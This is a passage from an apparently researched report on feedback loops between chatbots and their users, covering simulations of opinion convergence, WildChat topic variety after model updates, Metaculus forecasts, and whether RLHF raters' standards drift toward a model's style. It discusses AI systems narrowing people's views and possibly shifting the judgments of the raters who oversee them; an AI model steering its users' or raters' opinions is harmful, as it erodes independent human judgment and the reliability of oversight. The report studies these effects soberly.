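The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which the weight of old evidence is multiplied when it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, and early errors outweigh the new measurements. The result doesn't show how far off the group will be. If many people made independent measurements at the start, the value they lock in could be quite close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking could counteract the loop.

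They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, which summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models told to trust an authority. It is weak evidence about people, who also argue with each other and read the news.

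Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from people in the WildChat conversations. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They checked whether the trend in variety bent suddenly on the days when the site switched to a new version of GPT, since most outside influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend bent towards less variety at all three switches for which they had data.

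The overall trends are less consistent. The variety of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which didn't include the main measure (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and can't rule out other events at the same time.

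I think the causal reading has another problem, because a new version can answer differently for many reasons, and users will then write different follow-ups whether or not the developer trained it on earlier users' opinions. Separating these effects would take two versions released at the same time, with only one trained on recent feedback. Also, someone who asks about fewer moral questions hasn't necessarily adopted the chatbot's answers to them.

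In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for a shift in beliefs more directly, using the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made strongly correlated errors on 568 questions (r = 0.77), so people who consulted any of them could have been misled in the same direction. But on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts did not shift significantly towards the models' answers after Spiro accounted for everyone's movement towards the truth.

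This doesn't rule out an influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The second set of forecasts also dates from early 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so nobody could have copied its answers.

### Whether raters' standards drift

None of these studies followed raters inside a training loop. In the experiments and the month-long studies, people used an AI that wasn't retrained on their reactions. The podcasts and WildChat cover a period when OpenAI replaced its models, but they don't show that the people who changed had supplied the feedback for the next version.

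No study found for this report measures whether chatbot raters' standards change over successive rounds because of the model they are rating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) comes closest. It offers a framework for checking whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, but treats such distortion only as a possibility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends periodic audits, but gives no measurement. Meta's reward models failed on later batches, but new characters and replies could explain that without any change in the raters.

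Studies of other labelling work show that a person's accuracy can change as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 people whose accuracy at labelling images fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a 200-image session. The researchers were looking for such people, so this doesn't show how common they are. Boredom is also a likelier cause of the decline than any model's influence.

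Inconsistent ratings are easy to mistake for a change in the rater over time. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the typical annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated.

Repeating items without warning helps to separate changes in a rater's judgment from changes in the material being rated. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked annoying uses of a stock sentence pattern in research papers, and 80 items appeared twice without warning. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 items, and the other did so for 67. The second annotator also called more items annoying in the later batch (10.0% compared with 5.6%), but the rate was steady within each batch. That looks more like a change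 between labelling sessions than a gradual shift.

A chatbot developer could use the same method. It would save some pairs of replies from the first round and mix them into the tenth, for both the original raters and new ones who had never talked with the model. If only the original raters had come to prefer the chatty replies, working with the model would be the likely cause. Detecting a six-point shift, about the size of the one in the face experiment, would take roughly 1,100 independent judgements from each group, a small fraction of what developers already collect for training.
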